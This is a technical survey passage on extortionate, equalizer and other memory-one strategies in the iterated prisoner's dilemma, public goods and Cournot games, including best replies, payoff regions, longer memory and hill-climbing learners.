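X can enforce an extortionate line, and if the other two players act as a team, their best reply is to contribute every time. But each of them does better individually by not contributing. A player who stops saves 1 point per round and loses 2/3 of a point as its share of the smaller pot. The player loses another 2/15 of a point because X also contributes less often, so it gains 0.2 points overall. X's rule ties X's payoff to the average of the other two players' payoffs, which leaves those two in a dilemma with each other.

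The group's size also limits how much X can demand. If r is above N/(N − 1), the extortion factor can be at most r(N − 1)/[r(N − 1) − N]. The limit is 4 for three players with r = 2, and about 1.29 for ten players with r = 5. In a large group, the other players' contributions raise everyone's payoff, whether or not they contribute, so X can't get far enough ahead to enforce a larger factor by withholding its own single point.

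In a Cournot oligopoly, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, look for strategies that alternate between two quantities and force a linear relation between X's average profit and the average profit of the other firms. They prove that no such strategy is extortionate. X can match the others' average, and it can force some linear relations in which its profit varies less than theirs, including some in which its profit falls as theirs rises.

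The main obstacle is that the other firms can flood the market. Suppose they produce so much that the price drops to zero and they all make large losses. An extortioner X with a baseline of zero or more would then have to lose χ times as much, measured from that baseline, but X can't produce enough to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma with S + T above 2P, Y has no comparable way to lower both players' payoffs along the line X enforces.

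Equalizers don't exist in this market either. A rival that produces nothing earns zero whatever X does, so X can't fix the rival's profit at any other value. X can't fix it at zero, because a rival that floods the market makes a loss.

The strategy that matches the others' profit encourages cooperation between two firms, which in this setting means colluding to keep output low. In the example that Ueda and colleagues simulate, each firm can produce up to 2.5 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 2 minus total output, or zero if output is higher than 2. X usually produces 0.5 and occasionally floods the market. Y earns about 0.054 per round by producing the collusive quantity, 0.25, and about 0.051 by producing 1/3, the quantity that two selfish firms settle on in a single round. Full collusion is not quite the best reply, because Y earns slightly more by producing about 0.27 every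 round.

With three firms, X's encouragement to collude fails. The two firms facing X learned to produce the larger quantity in most rounds and earned about 0.040 each, although each would have earned 0.050 if both had colluded. As in the public goods game, X controls only the average earnings of the other two.

The proofs cover strategies that use two quantities. Ueda and colleagues expect more complicated strategies to do no better, because in games with finitely many moves, X can force a relation only if it can do so with just two moves. They note that if two firms can choose only the collusive quantity or the selfish one, the market becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both payoff conditions then hold, so X can extort again, and Y's best reply is to collude in every round.

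## What payoffs does any other memory-one strategy leave open?

An extortioner's four probabilities have to fit the extortion formula exactly. Four probabilities chosen at random will almost certainly fit no formula of this kind, and Y's reply can then move the two players' average payoffs around in a region that has some width. Y's best reply is the one that gives Y the highest average payoff in that region. Depending on X's strategy, this can mean always cooperating, always defecting or switching between the two.

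### A triangle

Suppose X looks only at Y's last move, cooperating with probability 0.6 after Y cooperated and 0.2 after Y defected. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, what the players can expect in a round then depends only on Y's last move and Y's present one:

| Y's last move | Y's present move | X expects | Y expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
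| Cooperate | Defect | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

Between any two switches from cooperating to defecting, Y must switch back once. The two middle rows therefore occur equally often in the long run, and together they average 2.5 for X and 2.0 for Y. Whatever Y does, the players' average payoffs are a weighted mean of three points, with X's payoff first: (3.8, 1.8) from Always Cooperate, (0.8, 1.8) from Always Defect and (2.5, 2.0) from alternating. The possible payoffs form the triangle with these corners, and Y's best reply is to alternate.

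Alternating works because Y defects in the rounds when X is more likely to cooperate. Defecting gains Y 1.6 points when X's chance of cooperating is 0.6, but only 1.2 points when it is 0.2. A Y who defects in half of the rounds should therefore do so in the rounds that follow its own cooperation.

The triangle is thin, covering 3% of the area of the kite that contains all possible payoff pairs. Y's average can vary only between 1.8 and 2.0, while X's can be anything from 0.8 to 3.8. The triangle's height is half the difference between X's two probabilities, multiplied by S + T − R − P. In a donation game, S + T − R − P is zero, so an X of this kind forces the payoffs onto a line.

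The same three replies are enough against any X who looks only at Y's last move. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that Y then has a deterministic best reply that depends only on Y's own last move. The four such rules are those three replies and repeating one's own last move, which amounts to always cooperating or always defecting.

### Eleven replies

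If X also reacts to its own last move, three replies are no longer enough. In *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, McAvoy and Nowak (2019) prove that if X's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff region is the convex hull of at most 11 points, each of which comes from a reply without randomness.

The table lists the 11 replies, with Y's probabilities in the order after CC, DC, CD, DD. The averages are for an X who plays (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), an example strategy from Wang and Lin.

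| Y's probabilities | In words | X's average | Y's average | Corner of the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Always Defect | 0.83 | 1.67 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Cooperate only after DD | 2.28 | 1.57 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Cooperate only after CD | 1.31 | 1.69 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Alternate | 2.56 | 1.63 | no |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | Do the opposite of X's last move | 3.19 | 1.57 | yes |
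| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Cooperate after CD and DC | 3.00 | 1.64 | no |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | Defect only after CC | 3.53 | 1.62 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.65 | 1.76 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Tit for Tat | 1.87 | 1.87 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | Defect only after DC | 2.95 | 1.89 | no |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always Cooperate | 3.67 | 2.00 | yes |

Six of the 11 points are corners of the region, and the other five lie inside it. McAvoy and Nowak draw the region for another X in the same game, and it also has six corners. For each of the 11 replies, they give a game and an X for which the region would be too small if that reply were left out, although none of those games is a prisoner's dilemma. They also note that X forces the payoffs onto a line only if all 11 points lie on one.

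Always Cooperate is the best reply in the table, yet this X is not an extortioner. Against Always Cooperate, X gains 2.67 above mutual defection and Y gains 1, but against Tit for Tat both gain 0.87. The strategy is a slightly altered equalizer. If X cooperated with probability 0.7 after CD, instead of 0.5, it would hold Y's average at exactly 2. Because X's changes still have to average to zero, the lower probability gives

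Y's average = 2 − 2 × share of CD,

and a Y who never defects never produces a CD round. Wang and Lin prove that Always Cooperate is a best reply to every equalizer altered in this way, and that none of these strategies is extortionate. If X lowers its probability after DC instead, playing (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), Y's average becomes 2 minus the share of DC. Y should then always defect, which earns it 2, while always cooperating earns 1.5.

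### Why Y never needs to randomise

Suppose Y changes only its chance of cooperating after CC and keeps its other three probabilities fixed. We can divide the game into stretches that each start with a CC round and end just before the next one. After the CC round, Y either cooperates or defects. Once Y has moved, the rest of the stretch doesn't depend on the probability Y changed, because Y uses it again only after the next CC. So there are two kinds of stretch, each with its own average length and average payoffs, and the probability determines only how common each kind is.

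The long-run averages are therefore a weighted mean of two fixed points. As any one of Y's four probabilities rises from 0 to 1, the pair of averages moves in one direction along the straight segment between those points. McAvoy and Nowak prove this by solving for the long-run shares.

The pair of average payoffs does not move in proportion to Y's probability of cooperating after CC, because the stretches differ in length. For the X in the table and a Y who cooperates after every outcome except possibly CC, stretches in which Y cooperates after CC last 1.5 rounds on average, and those in which Y defects last 4.7. If Y cooperates after CC with probability 1/2, about 76% of the rounds belong to the longer stretches, so the average payoffs are about three quarters of the way from the point for Always Cooperate to the point for defecting only after CC.

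Any reply's point thus lies between the points for two replies in which one of the probabilities is 0 or 1. Each of those lies between two more, and after four steps only the 16 replies made up entirely of zeros and ones are left. Five of them add nothing:

- (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) give the same averages as Always Defect. Y never cooperates again after its first defection, and X's randomising ensures that this defection comes.
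- (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) give the same averages as Always Cooperate, for the mirror-image reason.
- (1, 1, 0, 0) repeats Y's opening move, so it amounts to one of the two constant strategies.

From one end of each straight segment to the other, Y's average payoff rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. Y can therefore replace its probabilities with 0 or 1, one at a time, without lowering its average, so a randomised reply can at most tie with the best deterministic one.

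### Finding the best reply

If none of a memory-one X's cooperation probabilities is 0 or 1, Y can find a best reply by computing its average payoff for each of the 11 replies and choosing the reply with the highest. Y can skip this computation in some cases. X prefers the outcomes in the order DC, CC, DD, CD. Wang and Lin prove that Always Defect is a best reply if X's chance of cooperating never falls from one outcome to the next in this order, as with (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6).

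More generally, Y can treat X as part of its surroundings. Y is always in one of a few situations, its move earns a payoff and leads to the next situation with known chances, and X's strategy supplies those chances. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, and standard methods solve it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) works through a game against Tit for Tat that continues with probability 0.6. Y has only two situations to consider, since X is about either to cooperate or to defect. The method starts with a guess at what each situation is worth and keeps improving it:

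- If X is about to cooperate, the situation is worth the larger of 3 + 0.6 × (its own worth) and 5 + 0.6 × (the worth of the other situation).
- If X is about to defect, it is worth the larger of 0 + 0.6 × (the worth of the other situation) and 1 + 0.6 × (its own worth).

The guesses for Y's total payoff settle at 7.81 when X is about to cooperate and 4.69 when X is about to defect. Y earns these amounts by defecting in the first case and cooperating in the second, so the best reply is to alternate. Always cooperating would earn 7.5, but it earns more than alternating once the chance of another round exceeds 2/3.

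Wang and Lin use the same approach for an X who remembers several rounds and never acts with certainty, and show that Y still has a deterministic best reply. In their example, X cooperates with probability 0.1 if Y defected in both of the last two rounds and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Y's best reply is to alternate, because it then never defects twice in a row. Y expects 2.7 in rounds where it cooperates and 4.6 in rounds where it defects, an average of 3.65. Wang and Lin print 2.67, which is less than the 2.7 Y would earn by always cooperating.

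Finding the best reply is easier than describing the whole region of possible payoffs. Dimou and McAvoy point out that there is no known simple way to determine the region outside special cases, such as endless games where players choose between two moves.

### Partners and rivals

Sometimes X cares less about the exact shape of the region than about which pairs of payoffs it rules out. Hilbe and colleagues sort memory-one strategies on this basis:

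- **Partner:** X is never the first to defect, and whenever X averages less than R, Y does too. Y therefore can't gain from an unfair split.
- **Competitive, or rival:** X never averages less than Y.
- **Submissive:** X never averages more than Y.
- **Requiting:** X is never the first to cooperate, and whenever X averages more than P, Y does too.

For each class they find exact conditions on X's probabilities, along with two replies that are enough to test whether X belongs to it. In an endless game with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, these are:

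| Class | Condition on X's (p1, p2, p3, p4) | Replies to test |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | p1 = 1, p2 + p4 < 1, p2 + (2/3)p3 < 1 | Always Defect; defect only after CC |
| Rival | p4 = 0, p2 + p3 ≤ 1 | Always Defect; cooperate only after DD |
| Submissive | p1 = 1, p2 + p3 ≥ 1 | Always Cooperate; defect only after CC |
| Requiting | p4 = 0, p1 + 2p3 > 1, p2 + 4p3 > 1 | Always Cooperate; cooperate only after DD |

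The rival condition follows from the rule that X's changes average to zero. With p4 = 0, that rule says

p3 × share of DC = (1 − p1) × share of CC + (1 − p2) × share of CD.

If p3 is at most 1 − p2, the share of DC can't be smaller than the share of CD. X gets 5 points more than Y in a DC round and 5 fewer in a CD round, so X can't finish behind. (If p2 is 1, X also has to open with defection.)

Akin, who calls partner strategies "good", finds the partner condition in a similar way. Compared with mutual cooperation, Y gains 2 points in each CD round, loses 3 in each DC round and loses 2 in each DD round. With p1 = 1, the averaging rule ties the share of CD to the other two:

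(1 − p2) × share of CD = p3 × share of DC + p4 × share of DD.

The two inequalities in the table ensure that CD rounds are too few to make up for Y's losses, so Y averages less than 3 unless both players cooperate in almost every round.

Tit for Tat meets the partner condition. Generous Tit for Tat meets it if X forgives less than a third of Y's defections. At exactly a third, as in the earlier example, Y can defect every second round without lowering its own average payoff. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is also a borderline case with these payoffs. Against Always Defect, X alternates between cooperating and defecting, so Y gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, while X averages 0.5.

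Extortioners are rivals because their p4 is zero and, with the usual payoffs, the extortion formula gives p2 + p3 = 1 − 3φ(χ − 1), which is below 1. They can't be partners, because they sometimes defect after mutual cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues show that when S + T is above 2P, extortioners are exactly the zero-determinant strategies that are both competitive and requiting. Always Defect is also competitive, but it isn't requiting, since a Y who cooperates against it gets 0. Generous strategies are the zero-determinant strategies that are both partners and submissive.

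Rival strategies can have any p1, but an extortioner's p1 depends only on its p2 and p3. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) show that the extortioners form a triangle in the space of strategies. With the usual payoffs, these are the strategies with p4 = 0, p2 + p3 < 1 and p1 = (2(p2 + p3) + 1)/3.

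Outside this triangle, always cooperating may not be the best reply even if X is both competitive and requiting. If X plays (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0), always cooperating gives Y 1.67 and X 3.89. Y does better by defecting only after CC, which gives Y 1.88 and X 3.06.

Tit for Tat is both a partner and a rival in an endless game, and so is the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), whose user cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If the game can end, no strategy is both, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a rival with defection. Being both is also harder if the players sometimes make a move by mistake. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds such strategies only if X remembers at least four past moves, counting its own and Y's together. Among strategies based on the last three rounds, about four in ten million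 are both.

### Several opponents at once

Y's best reply may have to involve chance if Y must use the same strategy against several opponents. Wang and Lin give Y ten opponents. Y should always cooperate with nine of them, who play (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and always defect against the tenth, who plays (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6). The best memory-one reply without randomness is Tit for Tat, which averages 1.90. Y averages 2.02 by playing (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1), because it then defects in 30% of the rounds against each of the nine and in 73% of the rounds against the tenth.

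The segment argument fails here because each opponent has its own segment. When Y raises one probability, its average payoff may rise against some opponents and fall against others at different rates, so its overall average can peak at an intermediate value of that probability.

If Y could identify its opponent, which would require remembering more than the last round, it would average 2 against the nine and 4 against the tenth, or 2.2 overall. According to *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025), the best reply to an opponent drawn at random from a known set is in general hard to compute, changes as the game goes on and can't be written as a strategy with a fixed memory.

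In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) look for the best memory-one reply to a group of opponents. They show that Y's average against one opponent is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in Y's four probabilities. Neither expression contains the square of a probability, so Y's average against a single opponent can't peak partway along a segment where only one probability changes. Against a group, each probability in the best reply is 0, 1 or a value where the slope of Y's average with respect to that probability is zero. Solving for those values exactly becomes impractical as the equations grow, so they use Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to choose which strategy to try next.

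Glynatsi and Knight drew 1,000 random pairs of opponents and found a best memory-one reply to each pair. To see whether Y did well by extorting, they measured the squared distance from each reply to the nearest solution of the extortion equations. The median was 0.17, the mean 0.34 and the 95th percentile 1.05. They conclude that the best reply is often not extortionate.

Even a short distance is weak evidence of extortion. On the same measure, Knight and colleagues get 0.06 for Always Defect and 1.24 for Always Cooperate. The solution nearest to Always Defect has a χ of about −2.9, which isn't extortionate, so some of the replies with short distances may have been close to constant defection.

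## Does a longer memory help either player?

Remembering more than the last round does not help Y against a memory-one X, whose whole strategy is four probabilities. Press and Dyson prove that every long-memory strategy Y could use against such an X has a memory-one equivalent that gives both players the same average payoffs. This is also why 11 replies are enough to describe all the average payoffs possible against X.

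### Why Y's extra memory averages out

Suppose X is the extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and Y remembers the last two rounds, defecting if both players cooperated in both rounds and cooperating otherwise. In the long run 36% of rounds are CC, 14% are CD, 47% are DC and 3% are DD, so X averages 3.47 and Y averages 1.82.

Under this rule, CC never occurs more than twice in a row. Y cooperates after the 13 in 24 CC rounds that follow some other outcome, and defects after the 11 in 24 that follow another CC. If Y instead cooperates with probability 13/24 after any CC, and always cooperates after the other outcomes, the shares of the four outcomes and both players' average payoffs stay the same.

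The coin works as well as the rule because X's next move depends only on the last outcome. X cooperates with probability 11/13 after a CC round whether it was the first of a pair or the second, so what matters is how often Y defects after CC, not on which occasions. The same holds for the other three outcomes. The order of play changes, since the coin sometimes produces three CC rounds in a row and the rule never does, but average payoffs don't depend on the order. Press and Dyson write that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the ...".

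Y gains nothing by changing its strategy from round to round either. Suppose Y ignores X and repeats cooperate, cooperate, defect. Against the same extortioner, Y then cooperates after 38% of CC rounds, 56% of DC rounds and all CD and DD rounds. A memory-one Y with those four probabilities gets 1.68 and X gets 3.05, the same as when Y follows the repeating schedule. McAvoy and Nowak add that if Y's four probabilities may differ from one round to the next, a memory-one Y can match the chances of the four outcomes in every round, not just in the long run.

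The result for an X who looks only at Y's last move extends to longer memories. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that if X looks only at Y's last n moves, Y has a best reply that is a deterministic rule based only on Y's own last n moves. There are 16 such rules for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3.

### Where Y still needs a memory

The equivalent memory-one strategy depends on X's strategy. In the first example, each CC round that starts a pair leads to a second one with probability p1, X's chance of cooperating after CC. Y's matching probability is therefore 1/(1 + p1), which is 13/24 against the extortioner, 10/19 against (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and 2/3 against an X with p1 = 1/2. No single memory-one strategy can replace the two-round rule against all three. If Y has several opponents, it can also use its memory to tell them apart. In the earlier example with ten opponents, Y scored 2.2 points per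 round this way instead of 2.02.

Y also has to find the right four probabilities. Press and Dyson note that to compute the equivalent of a long-memory strategy, Y must play or simulate the game long enough to see how often that strategy cooperates after each outcome. In practice, a Y who doesn't know X's strategy needs some record of past rounds to work out a good reply, though it can discard the record afterwards.

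The theorem doesn't cover an X who adapts, because that X also has a long memory. Press and Dyson suggest that X could reward an arbitrary feature of Y's last thousand moves. For example, X might use equalizers to hold Y's average payoff at 3 after any thousand rounds in which Y cooperated at least 900 times, and at 1 after any other thousand. Y's play in one stretch then affects its payoff in the next, and a Y who learns this does better than one who treats each stretch as a separate game. Press and Dyson concede that this case is less clear-cut, since X and Y may each be trying to react to the other first. They advise X to change strategy only slowly.

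### An X who remembers a probability

A memory-one X remembers which move it made. McAvoy and Nowak introduced reactive learning strategies, in which X instead remembers the probability with which it chose that move and adjusts that probability after seeing Y's move.

One example is a gradual version of Tit for Tat. X starts by cooperating with probability 1/2. With a learning rate of 1/5, X moves this probability a fifth of the way toward 1 whenever Y cooperates and a fifth of the way toward 0 whenever Y defects. Five defections in a row by Y lower it to 0.16, and three rounds of cooperation then bring it back above 1/2.

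Every memory-one strategy has a learning version. If X's current chance of cooperating is s, the next one is a mixture of two of the original probabilities:

- after Y cooperates, s × p1 + (1 − s) × p3
- after Y defects, s × p2 + (1 − s) × p4.

The learning version of the extortioner changes its chance of cooperating from s to 7/26 + (15/26)s when Y cooperates, and to s/2 when Y defects. If Y always cooperates, s settles at 7/11. The memory-one extortioner then also cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, but its chance of cooperating keeps switching between 11/13 and 7/26.

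McAvoy and Nowak prove that the payoff region of the learning version is never larger than that of the original. This is because the memory-one X's actual move affects what it does next, so Y can use that move to predict X's later moves. The learning X discards its actual move, so Y learns nothing about later rounds from seeing it. Against the learning X, Y can reach exactly the payoffs it could reach against the memory-one X without seeing X's moves.

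The difference can be large. Take X's strategy (0.99, 0.4, 0.01, 0.01), which McAvoy and Nowak use with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1:

| X's version | Y's best reply | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | Tit for Tat | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Learning | Always Cooperate | 1.50 | 4.00 |

The memory-one X cooperates and defects in long runs, so Y does well by cooperating during the cooperative runs and defecting during the others. The learning X gives no such signal. A defection by Y cuts X's chance of cooperating by more than half, and the chance recovers very slowly, so Y should never defect. Neither version of X is an extortioner, but a selfish Y scores 2.5 points less than the learning version.

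If a memory-one strategy forces the players' payoffs onto a straight line, its learning version does too, but the reverse is not always true. McAvoy and Nowak give an example with payoffs of 3, 1, 2 and 0, which do not make a prisoner's dilemma. In their simulations, the payoffs stay on a line when one player uses the learning version of a strategy but spread over a region when that player uses the memory-one version.

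### No memory gives X a new line

Dimou and McAvoy show that if any strategy, however complicated and however much it remembers, forces a given relation between the two players' average payoffs, then a reactive learning strategy that mixes just two fixed responses forces it too. For an extortioner, the two responses are cooperation and defection, and the mixing weight is X's probability of cooperating.

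Dimou and McAvoy's proof starts with the complicated strategy. X can drop its own past moves from it by averaging over them, much as Y drops its extra history. After any sequence of moves by Y, X still has a definite lead to gain or give back over the rest of the game. Dimou and McAvoy take the sequences after which this lead is close to its highest and lowest possible values. X's play at those two extremes gives the two responses, and X can cover every case in between by blending them.

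To build such a strategy, they use what they call a next-round correction condition. Give each of X's moves a value in points, its potential. In every round, X's lead must equal the expected potential of X's next move minus the potential of its present one. For the extortioner with χ = 3, cooperation has a potential of 26 and defection has none:

| Outcome | Potential now | Expected potential next | X's lead |
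|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 26 | 11/13 × 26 = 22 | −4 |
| CD | 26 | 1/2 × 26 = 13 | −13 |
| DC | 0 | 7/26 × 26 = 7 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sum of X's leads, the potentials cancel as the changes did in the averaging argument, so X's average lead goes to zero.

The condition guarantees the relation, but X can sometimes force a relation without meeting the condition move by move. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, X gets −1 or −2 from one move and +1 or +2 from the other, depending on what Y does. If X chooses its move by tossing a fair coin every round, its expected payoff is fixed at zero, yet no pair of potentials satisfies the condition. The condition becomes both necessary and sufficient when applied to X's move probabilities instead of its actual moves.

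This argument also gives the shortest game in which X can force the relation. If the game continues with probability δ, the next round's potential counts δ times as much. Suppose cooperation is worth W points and X opens with defection. After CC, the condition becomes δ × p1 × W = W − 4, so W(1 − δ) is at most 4 because p1 is at most 1. After CD, it becomes δ × p2 × W = W − 13, so W is at least 13. Together these give δ ≥ 1 − 4/13 = 9/13, the same minimum as for memory-one extortioners, so a longer memory doesn't let X extort in a shorter game. For a general χ, the minimum is (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

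For other relations, mixed responses can reduce the average game length X needs. Suppose one of X's moves puts it between 1 and 4 points ahead of its target, depending on Y, and the other leaves it level or 1 point behind. If X blends the two plain moves, δ must be at least 3/4, an average of four rounds. If X replaces the first move with a fair coin toss between the two, the minimum δ drops to 2/3, an average of three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, this can matter only for downward-sloping lines with χ between −4 and −1.5.

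X can check whether a relation is possible by looking for one response that never leaves X behind the target and another that never puts X ahead of it, whatever Y does. Each requirement is a set of linear inequalities in the probabilities X gives to its moves, with one inequality for each move of Y. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can solve these, and a similar program finds the smallest δ. Searching through long-memory strategies directly would be impractical, because with two moves per player, a strategy that remembers ten rounds consists of more than a million probabilities.

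X can also weight the rounds in which it is ahead differently from those in which it is behind. This confines the payoffs to one side of a line rather than to the line itself. In Dimou and McAvoy's example, based on a generous line with χ = 2 and δ = 0.95, the payoffs spread over a region, and a selfish Y still does best by establishing mutual cooperation.

In the standard game, Always Cooperate is also a best reply to an X who has a long memory and enforces the extortion line, because the geometric proof depends only on that line and the convex hull of the payoffs.

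### Relations between successive rounds

Dimou and McAvoy's theorem covers relations in which each round contributes an amount that depends on that round alone. Ueda (2020), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, extends the averaging argument to strategies based on the last two rounds. With such a strategy, X can force relations that the theorem does not cover, by controlling the average of products such as X's payoff in one round multiplied by Y's in the next.

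One of Ueda's examples is an extended Tit for Tat. X cooperates after CC and defects after DD. When one player has just exploited the other, X's response depends on the round before:

- If nobody was exploited in that round, X tosses a fair coin.
- If the same player was exploited in that round too, X defects.
- If the roles were reversed, X cooperates.

With the usual payoffs, this forces X's average minus Y's to equal five times the difference between the share of rounds that repeat the previous round's exploitation and the share that reverse it. Ueda reads this relation as a kind of fairness condition, but it is a weak one. If X opens with two defections and Y always cooperates, the relation holds even though X defects forever and averages 5 while Y averages 0.

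*Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) gives examples of strategies with longer memories and shows that X can reduce the probability of chosen outcomes to zero. These strategies extend what X can control, but whether they have any advantage over memory-one strategies is unclear, according to Dimou and McAvoy.

### Forgiving mistakes without being exploited

The clearest benefit of a longer memory appears when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. The table shows what happens when X defects by mistake and both players use the same strategy:

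| Strategy of both players | Outcomes from the mistake onward |
|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | DC, CD, DC, CD and so on |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | DC, DD, then CC |
| Extended Tit for Tat | DC, then eventually CC or DD, each with probability 1/2 |
| TFT-ATFT | DC, DD, CD, then CC |

Ueda suggests that the coin tosses might make extended Tit for Tat robust to mistakes, and leaves open whether it is evolutionarily stable. It is not very robust against a copy of itself. Once play reaches DD, it stays there until the next mistake, which again leads to CC or DD with equal chances. If mistakes are rare, the two players therefore spend about half their time in mutual defection.

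TFT-ATFT (Tit for Tat and Anti-Tit for Tat) does better. X normally copies Y's last move. When X detects a mistake, it does the opposite of Y's last move until both cooperate again or Y has exploited X twice. In the sequence in the table, each player scores 6 points over the three rounds before cooperation resumes, 3 fewer than under mutual cooperation. With Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the player who made the mistake loses nothing and the other loses 5. Always Defect exploits Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in every second round, but it can exploit TFT-ATFT only after a mistake, and for no more than two rounds at a time.

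A memory-one strategy can't both be a rival strategy and sustain mutual cooperation with itself when players make mistakes. Suppose both players use the same rival strategy, with p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 of at most 1, and one of them defects by mistake. In the next round, the exploited player cooperates with probability p2 and the other with probability p3. They return to CC with probability p2 × p3 and move to DD with probability (1 − p2)(1 − p3), which is at least as large. Because p4 is zero, they stay at DD until another mistake puts them back in the same position. Mutual cooperation therefore takes up at most about half of the rounds.

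*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* calls strategies friendly rivals if they are both partners and rivals even when players make mistakes. About one in 8,000 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory are friendly rivals. CAPRI, a friendly rival with a three-round memory, cooperates with copies of itself and acts toward most other strategies like a player who never forgives a defection.

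A longer memory also lets X spread a punishment over more rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues study this in the donation game with cost c and benefit b. Suppose X always cooperates if Y has cooperated in all of the last n rounds, and otherwise reacts only to the number of Y's defections in those rounds. Y then has no reason to defect if each remembered defection lowers X's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). With c = 1, b = 2 and n = 2, the required reduction is 1/4. A defection saves Y 1 point, but X remembers it for two rounds and Y loses 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 in each, so Y gains nothing. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, does not meet this condition. By defecting every second round, Y avoids all punishment and averages 1.5 points per round instead of the 1 from mutual cooperation.

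### Longer memory in populations

Whether these advantages matter depends on the population. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* simulates players who imitate others with higher payoffs, occasionally try new strategies and sometimes make mistakes. When everyone plays everyone, remembering three rounds instead of one makes little difference, and friendly rivals make up only about one player in a thousand. Ordinary partners do well enough in large populations with a high benefit of cooperation, as do ordinary rivals in small populations with a low benefit.

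The result changes when players play only within small groups but sometimes copy players from other groups. Within a small group, doing better than the other members is an advantage, which favours rivals. Groups that cooperate also earn more than other groups, so outsiders imitate their members, which favours partners. Friendly rivals have both advantages. With a three-round memory, they become dominant and cooperation comes close to its maximum, even when the benefit of cooperating is too low to sustain it in an ungrouped population.

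*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that a longer memory promotes cooperation in endless games without mistakes, but helps little in short games because the players have too little history to use.

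## Do players who learn end up always cooperating?

Y can calculate a best reply if it knows X's four probabilities. Otherwise, it can learn by hill climbing: it changes its strategy slightly, keeps the change if its average payoff rises, and repeats. It doesn't need to know what X is trying to do. Y's strategy stops changing when no small change raises its payoff. That strategy may be a best reply, but a very different one might still give a higher payoff.

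### Ten climbs against an extortioner

Press and Dyson let a hill-climbing Y play against a fixed extortioner X with χ = 5 and the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1. Y can usually raise its score by moving in any of several directions, and the one it takes depends on how easily it can change each of its four probabilities, so they varied this across ten climbs. All ten, and a much larger number of other runs, ended at the highest averages possible in this setup, 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. Press and Dyson conjectured, but did not prove, that an uphill path to the top exists in every case.

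If Y starts by always defecting, every round is DD, so at first only Y's chance of cooperating after DD matters. As Y raises this chance from zero, its average payoff grows at a rate equal to the net gain from a single act of cooperation, calculated earlier. With the standard payoffs and χ = 5, the rate is 15/21 (about 0.71). Raising the chance from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.007 to Y's average and five times as much to X's. Once Y sometimes cooperates, the other outcomes occur too, and Y's other three probabilities begin to matter.

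### Why every uphill path reaches the top

Chen and Zinger pointed out that even if the conjecture is true, X can't be sure that Y will reach the top, because one uphill path may lead there and another to a lower peak. They proved that there are no lower peaks when S + T lies between 2P and 2R, so every uphill path ends at the highest payoffs on X's line. This holds for all the rising lines that X can force, including generous and fair ones.

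Their proof examines the slope, the rate at which a payoff changes when Y raises one of its four probabilities and keeps the other three fixed. On a rising line, Y's payoff goes up exactly when X's does, so the two payoffs' slopes have the same sign. Apart from factors that are always positive, the slope is the product of two expressions in the other three probabilities. Each expression changes at a constant rate as any one of those three varies, so its largest and smallest values occur where all three are 0 or 1. This leaves eight combinations to check for each slope. Either both expressions are positive or zero at all eight, or both are negative or zero at all eight, so the slope is never negative.

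The payoff conditions matter at these corners. For an extortioner facing Always Defect, one of the corner values is (S + T − 2P)/(R − P), which is positive only if S + T is above 2P. At Always Cooperate, another corner value is

1 − p1 × (S + T − R − P)/(R − P),

which can be negative only if S + T is above 2R.

A slope can be zero, because one of Y's probabilities has no effect if the outcome it applies to never occurs. But Chen and Zinger show that at least one of the four slopes is positive wherever the averages don't depend on the opening moves, and they deal with the remaining cases separately. Y can therefore stop only when every probability with a positive slope is already 1.

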